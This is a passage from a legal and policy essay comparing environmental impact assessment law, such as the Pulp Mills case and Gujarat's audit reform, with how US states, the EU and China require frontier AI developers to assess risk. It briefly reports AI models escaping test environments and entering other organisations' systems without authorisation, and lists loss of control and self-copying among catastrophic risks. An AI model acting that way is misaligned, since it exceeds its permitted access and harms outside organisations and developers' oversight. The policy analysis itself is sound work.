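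The researchers themselves suggest an innocent explanation. The process may discourage harmful projects early, so that only fairly benign ones reach the stage of a full statement. Many of the countermeasures may also work. But neither a reader nor an official could tell from the statements alone whether either is true.

Consultants want more work, which pushes them to make these choices in the client's favour. In Gujarat, a plant could shop around for an easy auditor, so a reputation for leniency was worth money. An assessment can favour the client without outright fraud. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological work by Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. EIANZ accepts that conscious and unconscious bias affects how practitioners choose their modelling assumptions. It also says reports tend to leave out uncertainty,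 partly because the writers want to look confident and avoid challenge.

Credit ratings are a useful comparison because, like impact assessments, they are judgements about the future. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one that charges the companies it rates and one that charges investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake.

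Each of these choices is defensible on its own. If an affected State objected that four years was too short or that a countermeasure was unlikely to work, the company's consultants could give a reason for the choice.

### The developer's knowledge of its own project

The usual defence of the arrangement is that nobody knows a project as well as the company that designs it. The company can also change the design when its study finds a problem, and it pays for work that taxpayers would otherwise fund. The British audit shows that the resulting forecasts can be good, and EcoMetrix's finding that Botnia's mill performed as predicted supports this. Government inspectors are not automatically better. Gujarat's High Court introduced private audits in 1996 because it thought state inspections were failing.

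The Gujarat trial is consistent with most of this defence. The reform changed who chose the auditors, who paid them, and whether anyone checked their work, but private auditors still visited the plants and took samples there. A company's knowledge is a good reason to let it supply the data and draft the study, but a much weaker reason to let it choose the only outsider who reviews the result.

### What carries over to AI

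AI developers and the testers they hire have almost the same incentives as Gujarat's textile plants and their auditors. A developer that assesses its own model decides which dangers to test for, what result counts as dangerous, and whether its safeguards are good enough. An outside tester it hires will probably want the next contract, and there are far fewer frontier developers than textile plants in Gujarat, so losing one client would hurt the tester more. A law that only required developers to hire an auditor would recreate the system Gujarat had before the reform.

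AI developers could also downgrade impacts on the basis of planned countermeasures. A developer might report that its model could help someone attack a power station, then rate the risk as acceptable because the model refuses such requests. Officials reviewing that report should ask for evidence that the model keeps refusing when a user is determined to get an answer. Singh and colleagues could not find comparable evidence for the countermeasures in the impact statements.

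AI risks are often harder to measure than the pollution audited in Gujarat. There, the auditors and the engineers who checked them measured the same pollutants at the same points in the plant, using the same technology and standard procedures, so a large and consistent gap between their readings meant that the auditors were wrong or lying. Many AI risks have no agreed measuring instrument and no legal limit like the 150 milligrams per cubic metre that Gujarat set for suspended particles. Two honest testers could disagree about whether a model can help an attacker because one of them was better at drawing out what it can do. Nobody would know which tester had missed something, and cutting that tester's pay for an honest mistake would be unfair.

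Comparing forecasts with outcomes would not help much either. Water samples can test a mine's predictions every year, but an AI developer's prediction that its model will not contribute to a catastrophe stays untested until one happens.

An outsider with access could still check some of a developer's claims by rerunning the company's tests on the same model with the same settings, confirming how much computing power the training used, and reading the full results to see whether the company left out the bad ones. These checks would expose invented or selected results, but a badly chosen test, like an impact assessment that stops four years after a mine closes, would go undetected.

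A host State could copy two parts of the reform without any agreed measurement, by choosing the tester itself and paying the tester from a levy on developers. But Duflo and colleagues thought the parts of the reform depended on one another. They argued that without the threat of re-measurement, side payments could easily undermine a higher fee. A State that made only these two changes should not count on an 80 per cent fall in false reports.

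## What the law of AI-hosting States requires today

If *Pulp Mills* applied to a frontier model, a court would look first to the host State's domestic law to determine what the assessment had to contain. Most of the leading developers are in the United States, where Congress has passed no law requiring them to assess their models for severe risks. California, New York and Illinois have passed statutes that partly fill this gap. Although the three are not States in international law, their statutes are part of US domestic law, and the United States would be responsible to other countries for anything the statutes omit.

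Only California's law is fully in force. Its Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as the first state law to mandate independent safety audits. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its main duties, on safety frameworks and audits, start a year later.

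Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard because developers will operate in all three states. That standard is vulnerable to federal action. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and The National Law Review notes that Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act days after President Trump signed an executive order targeting state regulation of AI.

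The federal government's own contribution is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to any developer that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. It imposes extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". The European Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 that describes one way to meet these duties. In China, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (2023) require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for services that could influence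 public opinion.

| | California and New York | Illinois | White House Accord | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe-risk assessment required? | Yes, through the developer's own framework | The same, from 2028 | Monitoring of dangerous capabilities; voluntary | Yes, for systemic risk | Yes, but mainly of unlawful content |
| Who writes it? | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Service provider, or a firm it hires |
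| When is it due? | By release | By release | During training and deployment | Before release, with earlier checks under the Code | Before public release |
| Harm abroad covered? | Not excluded | Not excluded | Not specified | Risk defined by effects in the Union | Not specified |
| Outside check? | None required | Annual audit of compliance, from 2028 | External auditor | Commission may evaluate; the Code often requires outside evaluators | Officials review the filing |
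| Published? | Framework and summaries, with redactions | The same, plus a redacted audit report | Not specified | Summaries, where needed | List of registered services |
| Updated? | Framework reviewed yearly; new report for a new or substantially modified model | The same | Continuing monitoring | Throughout the model's life | Changes to the filing |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation; in New York, $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million | None | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Suspension of the service and penalties under other laws |

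### Developers write the rules they must follow

SB 53 requires a large developer to write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it, but does not directly order the developer to carry out an assessment. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten matters, including deciding which capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, applying safeguards, using outside evaluators and protecting unreleased models from theft. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of the risk assessments it carried out under the framework, with their results.

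The statute lets the developer decide which tests to run and what result would be too dangerous. An analysis for the California State Assembly called this "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Read literally, the law might even let a developer comply by stating in its framework that it uses no outside evaluation, though the attorney general would probably object.

New York's wording is slightly stricter than California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the frameworks required by the two states identical, and they do share the same ten headings. But the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one, which gives officials slightly more to enforce.

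The International Court of Justice left the content of an impact assessment to the host State, and AI-hosting States have left most of it to the developer. If a court accepted both steps, a company could change what the United States owed its neighbours by editing its own policy.

The statutes do make the policy, once a voluntary promise, legally enforceable. A large developer that breaks its own framework is liable to a civil penalty in all three states. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance, unless it speaks reasonably and in good faith.

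But the developer can change its commitments without any official's approval. It must review its framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. A developer that expects to break a commitment can therefore withdraw it first. One that wants to avoid penalties also has a reason to write vaguely, because a commitment to "consider" something is hard to violate.

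SB 53's ten headings still give a court more to apply than Uruguay's law seems to have given in *Pulp Mills*. They cover safeguards and their adequacy, which are also among the eight items in UNEP's Principle 4. They omit three other items on UNEP's list: alternatives to the project, gaps in knowledge, and likely effects on other States. A developer could therefore comply fully with SB 53 without addressing any of the three.

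The California legislature designed the law this way to use the industry's expertise and improve on existing practice. It found that the major developers already published frameworks as "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. This approach is a sensible way to start regulating a technology that companies understand better than officials do. It is less satisfactory as a statement of what a State owes to other countries, which had no say in the law.

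### Which harms count

All three states define "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

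The definition does not limit the victims to Americans, and a developer that counted only deaths within the United States would be misreading the law. In that respect the statutes do better than Nicaragua's dredging study. However, they do not require the developer to look separately at conditions in other countries.

The threshold is also much higher than international law's threshold of "significant" harm. An accident that killed 40 people across a border would surely be significant, but SB 53 would not require a developer to assess that risk. The developer would not have to assess a long series of smaller accidents either, because the damage must arise from a single incident.

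The gap is more serious for cyberattacks. Suppose again that a model could help a skilled attacker shut down another country's power stations. The statutory definition covers expert help only with the listed weapons, and cyberattacks only if the model carries them out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". An attack that a person directs with the model's help seems to fall outside the definition, however many people it kills. A developer may well test for it anyway, but the United States could not cite these laws as requiring the test.

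The definition also excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government", so an assessment can omit what American intelligence agencies or armed forces might do with the model abroad. Some affected States would worry about that use most.

The developer of a frontier model needs a framework and has to summarise its risk assessments only if its corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A smaller company that trained one would have to publish only basic facts, such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses.

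A company's revenue has little to do with how dangerous its model is, though it is a fair guide to whether the company can afford compliance. It is therefore a poor basis for the objective screening that the International Court of Justice requires, since a well-funded start-up with few customers could build a dangerous model and still escape screening. The legislature foresaw part of this problem and required the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, from January 2027, whether to update the definitions.

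European Union law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations (DLA Piper 2025). That threshold is a tenth of California's, and the law has no revenue test. Article 55 of the AI Act requires the developer to evaluate the model, test it against deliberate attack, and "assess and mitigate" systemic risks. The statute imposes this duty to assess regardless of what the developer has promised. The Code of Practice names four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Cyber offence includes help for a human hacker.

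However, the European text covers harm abroad more narrowly than the American ones do. Article 55 refers to systemic risks "at Union level", and the Act defines such a risk by its impact on the Union's market or society. France, which hosts the developer Mistral, could not assume that a study written to this definition met its duty to Brazil or India. The gap may be small in practice, because a model that can help make a biological weapon is dangerous everywhere.

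China's Interim Measures require an assessment for services with "public opinion attributes" or the capacity to mobilise society. The technical criteria mostly concern a chatbot's output, such as political content, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. The Measures do not apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. A neighbouring State that feared an AI-assisted epidemic would learn little from such an assessment.

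### When the assessment is due

*Pulp Mills* requires an assessment before a project goes ahead. The American statutes require the developer to publish its risk summaries "before, or concurrently with, deploying" a model. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, except when the access is mainly for the third party to develop or evaluate the model. A company can therefore train a model and use it internally for months before the first public report is due.

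Some rules apply to internal use. The framework must cover it, and every three months a large developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of the resulting catastrophic risk. The word "any" suggests that the developer reports whatever assessments it has made. The developer can choose another reasonable schedule, but New York's office must agree to it.

Recent accidents show that a model under test can harm outsiders, possibly in another country, before its developer has to publish anything about its risks. Mascellino reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and then got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

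New York and Illinois require a large developer to have one document, a current disclosure statement, before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts, but none of the items the law lists concerns risk, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. In New York, the statement must contain "all the information required by the office", a new oversight body that the Act authorises to make rules. The office might use these powers to ask for a risk assessment before a large training run, though a developer would probably challenge a rule that went so far beyond the rest of the Act.

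European law applies earlier in a model's life. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the computing threshold, and it may learn this before training has finished. Developers must also assess risks from a model's development. Signatories to the Code agree to carry out lighter evaluations at set points during development and to send the Commission's AI Office a full report on the model by the time they release it.

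A host State could not defend late assessments by citing its own statute, because Pulp Mills leaves only the content of an assessment to domestic law. The United States would have to argue that a model's implementation begins at release. That argument would be good for a product that does nothing until customers receive it, but it is weak for a model that, before release, already runs inside the company, writes the company's software and has sometimes got out of its test environment.

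### Who checks the developer

California law does not require any official to review a framework or a published risk report. The state's Office of Emergency Services must review reports of critical safety incidents, which developers have to file within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The office also receives the summaries on internal use, but the statute does not specify what it should do with them. This is very close to the hard case of a State that accepts a developer's report unread, except that California does not require the developer to submit the framework.

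California's one other way of learning that a developer's reports are wrong is through whistleblowers. A frontier developer may not punish employees who work on safety incidents for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also maintain an anonymous internal reporting channel. A good whistleblower may be more useful to a State than many published frameworks, but the State cannot rely on one coming forward.

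New York considered requiring outside audits but dropped the idea. An earlier text of the RAISE Act would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The final version follows California's law. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* reports that New York still requires a single audit once a developer becomes large enough, but the amended Act contains no such duty.

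Illinois has moved furthest from the pattern among the three states. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as one from documents that developers create to independent verification. From 2028, a large developer must hire a third party every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version that the state Senate passed, sets out how this works:

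- the auditor must be competent, and must have experience of employing or hiring people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models;
- neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result;
- the auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, although the developer can restrict note-taking or insist that the auditor read them on its premises;
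- the report must describe the auditor's methods, any conflicts of interest and any material failure to comply;
- within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which largely means whether it has followed its own framework. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls. But the bill does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework's thresholds are sensible or whether the model is safe, so a developer that wrote an undemanding framework and followed it could receive a clean audit.

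The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as plants did in Gujarat before its reform. The ban on fees that depend on the result is useful, but a lenient auditor can still expect to be hired again. Even Gujarat's old rules required auditors to rotate and audit teams to be recertified, but the engrossed bill requires neither, and nobody repeats a sample of the auditor's tests.

New York and Illinois already charge large AI developers for the cost of state oversight, so either state could use such charges to pay for auditors it chooses.

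The bill's redaction rules are another weakness that would matter to an affected State. The bill gives Illinois's emergency agency and attorney general a redacted copy of the audit report, and their right to request the report is also subject to redactions. Officials may therefore know little more than the public about the parts that the developer considers sensitive. If another country sued, the United States might have no complete record of its own showing that anyone acting for the government had examined the risk.

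The Accord also provides for outside auditors. According to Mascellino, it has four layers: controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the company's board. The Accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some in early December 2026, as reported in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to set minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold the first meeting of its board committee.

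It is slightly odd that the companies will hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. The standards are also internal, so the auditor may again be measuring a company against its own rules. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Desai, who heads an assessment firm, sees a "giant loophole" in the Accord and asks who audits the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited audits of this kind and would gain from a requirement to use them, but the question is fair.

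The Accord would be of limited legal help to the United States, because a voluntary agreement is neither legislation nor part of an authorisation process. The United States could still cite it as evidence of care. But an affected State could also use the Accord against the United States, by arguing that the President had endorsed outside audits and oversight during training as proper safeguards and then left the companies free to ignore them.

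In the European Union, developers still write their own assessments, but the Commission makes the final decision. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, demand access to the model, and order the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models. Signatories to the Code write their own frameworks and choose their own risk thresholds, much as developers do in California, but in many cases they must also use independent outside evaluators. A company that does not sign, such as Meta, which refused in 2025, must satisfy the Commission that it complies with the Act in some other way.

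Other governments can borrow these requirements. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would treat certain developers as complying with one of its duties if they agreed to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the European Act, which covers codes of practice. The United States could then take some of the content for its assessments from these requirements instead of drafting it.

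Chinese officials have the most direct control over release. The provider carries out the security assessment or hires someone to do it, but the authorities review the filing, and the Cyberspace Administration of China publishes lists of the services it has registered. California has no such official check, although China applies its check mainly to speech.

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested frontier models since 2023 by agreement with developers, sometimes before release. This testing gives the government expertise and its own evidence of the risk, so it does not have to rely on the developer's. But developers take part voluntarily, and the arrangement gives the government no power to require testing.

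### What other States can see, and what a breach costs

Publication is the best feature of the American laws for an affected State, since customary law does not require it. Anyone in the world can read the frameworks and risk summaries that SB 53 requires. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* allows a developer to make redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years, so a later court could ask for it.

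Individual incident reports and the summaries on internal use stay confidential. None of the three statutes requires anyone to warn a foreign government or provides for scrutiny by a neighbouring State. California's authorities may pass incident reports to the federal government, which could then choose to notify an affected State.

The penalties are small. California's maximum for one violation is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold for a large developer, and 0.01 per cent for a company with $10 billion in revenue. The European maximum of 3 per cent would be $300 million for the larger company. Only the attorney general can sue for California's penalty, and New York and Illinois rule out private lawsuits based on their Acts.

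Bad publicity may deter a developer more than a $1 million penalty would, especially if the developer sells to governments and banks. But if a State's largest penalty was less than the cost of the tests a developer had skipped, the State would find it hard to show that it enforced its rules with due diligence.

### Federal proposals and the case for restraint

Congress may still replace the state laws. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and it would have let the government block a model only by proving in court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic said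 that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and that it would be rewritten.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a stronger plan a month later in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would make risk assessments and outside testing mandatory, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Of all the American measures, enacted or proposed, this plan comes closest to the prior assessment that *Pulp Mills* requires, because officials could act before a training run, not only after it. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

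That suspicion is reasonable when a company drafts its own regulation, and heavy duties tend to favour firms that can afford large compliance departments. California's legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Stricter laws can also be hard to pass. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and SB 53 is its much narrower successor.

Hochul's complaint about specificity is harder to dismiss than the complaint about cost. If a statute requires an "adequate" assessment without defining the term, companies have to guess what to do, but any particular tests written into it may be obsolete within a year. Leaving the details to developers avoids both problems. The Illinois audit also met resistance, and PYMNTS names TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, in its account of the pushback. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech,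 replied by comparing AI to cars and air travel, where governments had responded to danger with safety measures rather than bans.

These objections are mostly about what an assessment should contain, and *Pulp Mills* gives a host State broad discretion over that. They are much weaker as reasons for letting training begin before anyone has assessed the risk, or for having no official read the assessment. A government can require an early assessment, and have someone competent check it, without prescribing any tests.

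## How a non-binding standard can become the legal measure

A government that does not want to write its own tests into law can use someone else's technical standard. Most such standards do not bind States, but a court may still judge a State's conduct by one. The case law suggests four ways this can happen: a treaty can direct States to follow the standard, both sides in a dispute can accept it as good practice, due diligence can oblige a State to consider it, or the State can adopt it into its own law. If any of these is possible for AI, a public standard might supply part of the content that *Pulp Mills* left to the host State.

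### A treaty clause

In Article 41(a) of the 1975 Statute, Argentina and Uruguay promised to prevent pollution by making rules in keeping, "where relevant", with "the guidelines and recommendations of international technical bodies". Argentina called this a referral clause and argued that it brought duties from other treaties into the Statute, including a duty to use the best available techniques from a convention on persistent organic pollutants. On that view, Uruguay would have breached the Statute simply by allowing a mill with inferior equipment.

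The International Court of Justice disagreed, holding in paragraph 196 that the clause governs the rules each State writes for itself. A State must keep its own regulations in line with the guidelines, but the guidelines do not become treaty obligations. The Court added in paragraph 197 that domestic rules must conform to international agreements but need only "take account of" internationally agreed technical standards.

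The duty to take account of a guideline is modest. A State must consider the guideline but could probably depart from it for a good reason. The Court did not examine how Uruguay had taken account of UNEP's 1987 Principles, so the judgment gives little indication of how strictly a court would apply the duty.

Article 41(b) is stricter because it forbids both countries to lower their technical requirements against water pollution or reduce the penalties. A similar clause on AI could stop a host State from weakening a standard after adopting it. It might even prevent Congress from replacing California's statute with a weaker federal one.

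No such clause covers frontier models. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires its parties to provide for the assessment of AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but leaves the method to them. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments that regulate products to base their regulations on relevant international standards, but it does not require them to regulate. If States can agree on rules for assessment, they can go further and write them into the treaty itself, as they did in the high seas agreement.

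### Good practice that both sides accept

The Court used a non-binding document most directly when it considered the mill's equipment. Argentina complained that Botnia's mill had no third stage of effluent treatment and no empty basin to catch spills. Uruguay answered that a third stage would use more energy and chemicals and produce more sludge and carbon emissions. To decide whether the mill used the best available techniques, the Court used a reference document on the pulp and paper industry that the European Commission had issued in December 2001. Neither country belongs to the European Union, but both had treated the document as the industry standard.

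The mill used the Kraft process, which by the Commission's count already accounted for about 80 per cent of the world's pulp production. In paragraph 225, the Court found no evidence that the mill fell short of the best available techniques in its discharges per tonne of pulp.

Four features made the European document usable:

- a public body had written it;
- it described processes and equipment in technical detail;
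- it gave figures that a court could compare with a mill's discharges;
- both sides accepted it.

The parties' acceptance of the European document probably mattered most in law, because the Court did not have to explain why it should apply to a South American river. In practice, the most important factor was that the document contained figures. Without them, the judges would have had to choose between two sets of experts' descriptions of a good mill.

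But the Court used the document only to judge the mill's technology, and the two countries had no agreed document for judging the assessment. *Pulp Mills* is therefore good authority for judging a product by an agreed standard, but it supports judging an assessment that way only by analogy.

The document also helped the host State. Once the Court had an industry standard, it did not separately decide in this part of the judgment whether a stretch of river with reverse flows needed more treatment than usual. An AI developer could benefit in the same way, because doing what its competitors do would look like good practice even if its model were more dangerous than theirs.

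### Due diligence and "current standards"

If due diligence itself incorporated the standard, an affected State would not need the host's agreement to it. The 2025 climate opinion addresses this in paragraphs 283 to 289 of the United Nations text. Due diligence becomes more demanding as the danger rises, and may also do so as scientific or technical knowledge improves. States must "actively pursue" the information they need to judge the risk. The Court expects them to use readily available technology that can deal with a danger, although cost and a State's resources affect what is reasonable.

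If the same reasoning applied to AI, a rich host State could not excuse itself by saying it had never asked what a model could do. If a test for a dangerous capability were cheap and in common use, a State that let a developer skip it would struggle to show that it had been diligent.

The opinion is more guarded about standards. The Court began by repeating from its 1997 judgment in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, that "current standards must be taken into consideration" in evaluating environmental risks. It then wrote that such standards "may arise from binding and non-binding norms" and may be found in treaties, custom, certain decisions that States take at climate conferences, and "recommended technical norms and practices, as appropriate".

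A State must consider a non-binding standard but need not comply with it, and "may" and "as appropriate" leave room to argue that a particular document does not count. A host State that explained why another method suited its developers better could still be diligent. It could not simply assert that the standard was irrelevant, because under paragraph 300 what diligence requires must be judged objectively. Calling the whole effort voluntary would not help either. In discussing the duty to co-operate, the Court refused to let States present their climate policies as "an entirely voluntary contribution which cannot be subjected to scrutiny".

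The Court also said in its 1997 judgment, and repeated in paragraph 313, that States must give new standards "proper weight" when they continue activities begun in the past as well as when they plan new ones. Applied to AI, this would mean that a host State could not insist that the standards in force when a company trained its first model should govern its tenth.

In *Stringent due diligence under customary international law*, Foster counts international rules and standards as one of seven elements in the Court's account of diligence. Foster also thinks the opinion consolidates diligence as an emerging "global regulatory standard" that courts read into treaties and custom generally. If that is right, an affected State could more easily apply these paragraphs to AI, although the authorities they cite are all environmental.

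The Court went furthest in paragraphs 314 and 315, where it held that full compliance with the climate treaties "suggests", but does not prove, that a State has substantially met its customary duties. A State outside the treaties that does not co-operate in an equivalent way has the "full burden" of showing that its policies conform to custom. Foster wonders whether this reverses the usual burden of proof. A similar rule for AI might require a State that ignored a recognised standard to justify its own method. But the climate treaties are binding and nearly universal, so a voluntary standard for company managers could hardly carry the same weight.

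The Court could also rely on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as authoritative science. The nearest equivalent for AI is the International AI Safety Report. Its first full edition, published in January 2025, records considerable disagreement among experts about the most serious risks.

### Adoption into domestic law

The simplest route is for the host State to adopt the standard in its legislation or authorisation process, because *Pulp Mills* already refers a court to both. In paragraph 200, the International Court of Justice included each country's own regulations, within the limits of the Statute, among the rules by which it would measure a breach. The joint river commission had set general limits for only a few kinds of discharge, such as oils and greases. For most of the disputed pollutants, the Court used a Uruguayan decree and the mill's permit.

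One of those limits came from the mill's own environmental impact assessment, which used a maximum of 6 milligrams per litre for a group of chlorine compounds known as AOX. Uruguay's environment ministry then prescribed that figure, and the Court applied it as the legal limit. The mill's discharge reached 13 milligrams per litre on 9 January 2008, but the Court found no breach, because the permit allowed yearly averaging for such substances and nobody had shown that the reading was more than an isolated episode.

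AI-hosting States have begun to refer loosely to public standards. In California, a developer's framework must cover ten matters, including how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. The developer has to describe its approach but need not adopt any particular standard. A Texas law in force since January 2026 gives a company a defence if it finds a violation through its own internal review and substantially complies with a recognised framework for managing AI risk. The European Union's Code of Practice has a firmer legal status because following it is one accepted way to meet the AI Act's duties. The minimum standards due under the White House Accord will be internal to each company rather than public.

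One weakness of domestic adoption is that the host State chooses the standard and can drop it. But while the standard remains law, a tribunal can use it against the State, as the South China Sea tribunal did with China's own assessment statute.

### Six public documents on AI

At least six public documents might become the legal measure in one of these ways. Two come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards bodies. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. India has adopted it word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on assessing an AI system's impact. ISO/IEC settled its text in a final draft, *Information technology — Artificial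 intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), and published the standard that May.

The third, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. The other three come from intergovernmental bodies. In November 2024, a Council of Europe committee adopted HUDERIA, a method for assessing AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has issued due diligence guidance for responsible AI and runs the reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, a set of voluntary commitments for developers of advanced AI.

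| | Author | What an assessor does | Threshold for unacceptable risk | Catastrophic or cross-border harm | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | Sets up a management system; assesses risks and impacts at planned intervals | The organisation sets its own | Covers harm to societies; neither kind singled out | National standard in India and Australia; companies can obtain certification |
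| ISO/IEC 42005 | ISO and IEC | Records the system, the people affected, benefits, harms, failures and misuse | The organisation sets its own | Covers harm to societies; neither kind singled out | British edition; guidance only |
| NIST framework | US government agency | Governs, maps, measures and manages risks | No figure; development should stop where catastrophic risk is present | Catastrophic risk mentioned; harm abroad not separate | Voluntary; some US state laws refer to NIST's work |
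| HUDERIA | Council of Europe committee | Analyses context, consults those affected, rates impacts, plans mitigation | No figure | Reached through human rights, including the right to life | Voluntary for governments and companies |
| OECD guidance | OECD | Finds, prevents, tracks, reports and remedies harm | No figure; worst and likeliest harms first | Covers a company's operations abroad | Builds on guidelines that about 50 governments support |
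| Hiroshima reporting framework | G7 and OECD | Answers a public questionnaire on risks and safeguards | No figure | Weapons, cyberattack and critical infrastructure named in the code | 20 organisations in the first round |

### How they compare with the pulp document

Public authorship is the easiest feature to find. The Court treated UNEP as an international technical body, and the OECD, the Council of Europe and probably ISO would qualify too. NIST is a national agency, so its framework would not fit a clause like Article 41(a). But if the United States were the respondent, it could hardly dismiss a framework that its own government wrote under an act of Congress, after three public workshops and comments on two drafts.

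ISO/IEC 42005 has the most detail on assessment itself and includes a template. Its headings cover the system's purpose, its intended and unintended uses, the places and languages in which people will use it, everyone it may affect, its failures and the measures against harm. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42005:2025* (2025), the British edition, describes a taxonomy of harms and benefits that covers safety and security as well as fairness and privacy. A judge could compare a two-page study of a frontier model with this document and quickly list what was missing. However, the headings omit alternatives to the project and likely effects on other States, both of which are on UNEP's list.

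The treatment of misuse is a more serious gap. In the final draft, ISO/IEC define "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that can result from "readily predictable behaviour of intended users". That covers a customer who trusts a chatbot's medical advice too much, but not clearly an attacker who uses a model to shut down power stations. ISO/IEC 42001 is broader. Organisations following its guidance would analyse "how actors can misuse AI systems", but the examples are mostly about elections, deepfakes and social bias.

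The Hiroshima code is the better text for such a challenge. It lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, offensive cyber capabilities, interference with critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves. California's definition of catastrophic risk seems to leave out a cyberattack that a person directs with a model's help, and a court could rely on the code to find that a careful developer would test for that risk. The reporting framework is less useful because it lets developers describe in their own words how they identify and manage risks, and has no rule against vague answers.

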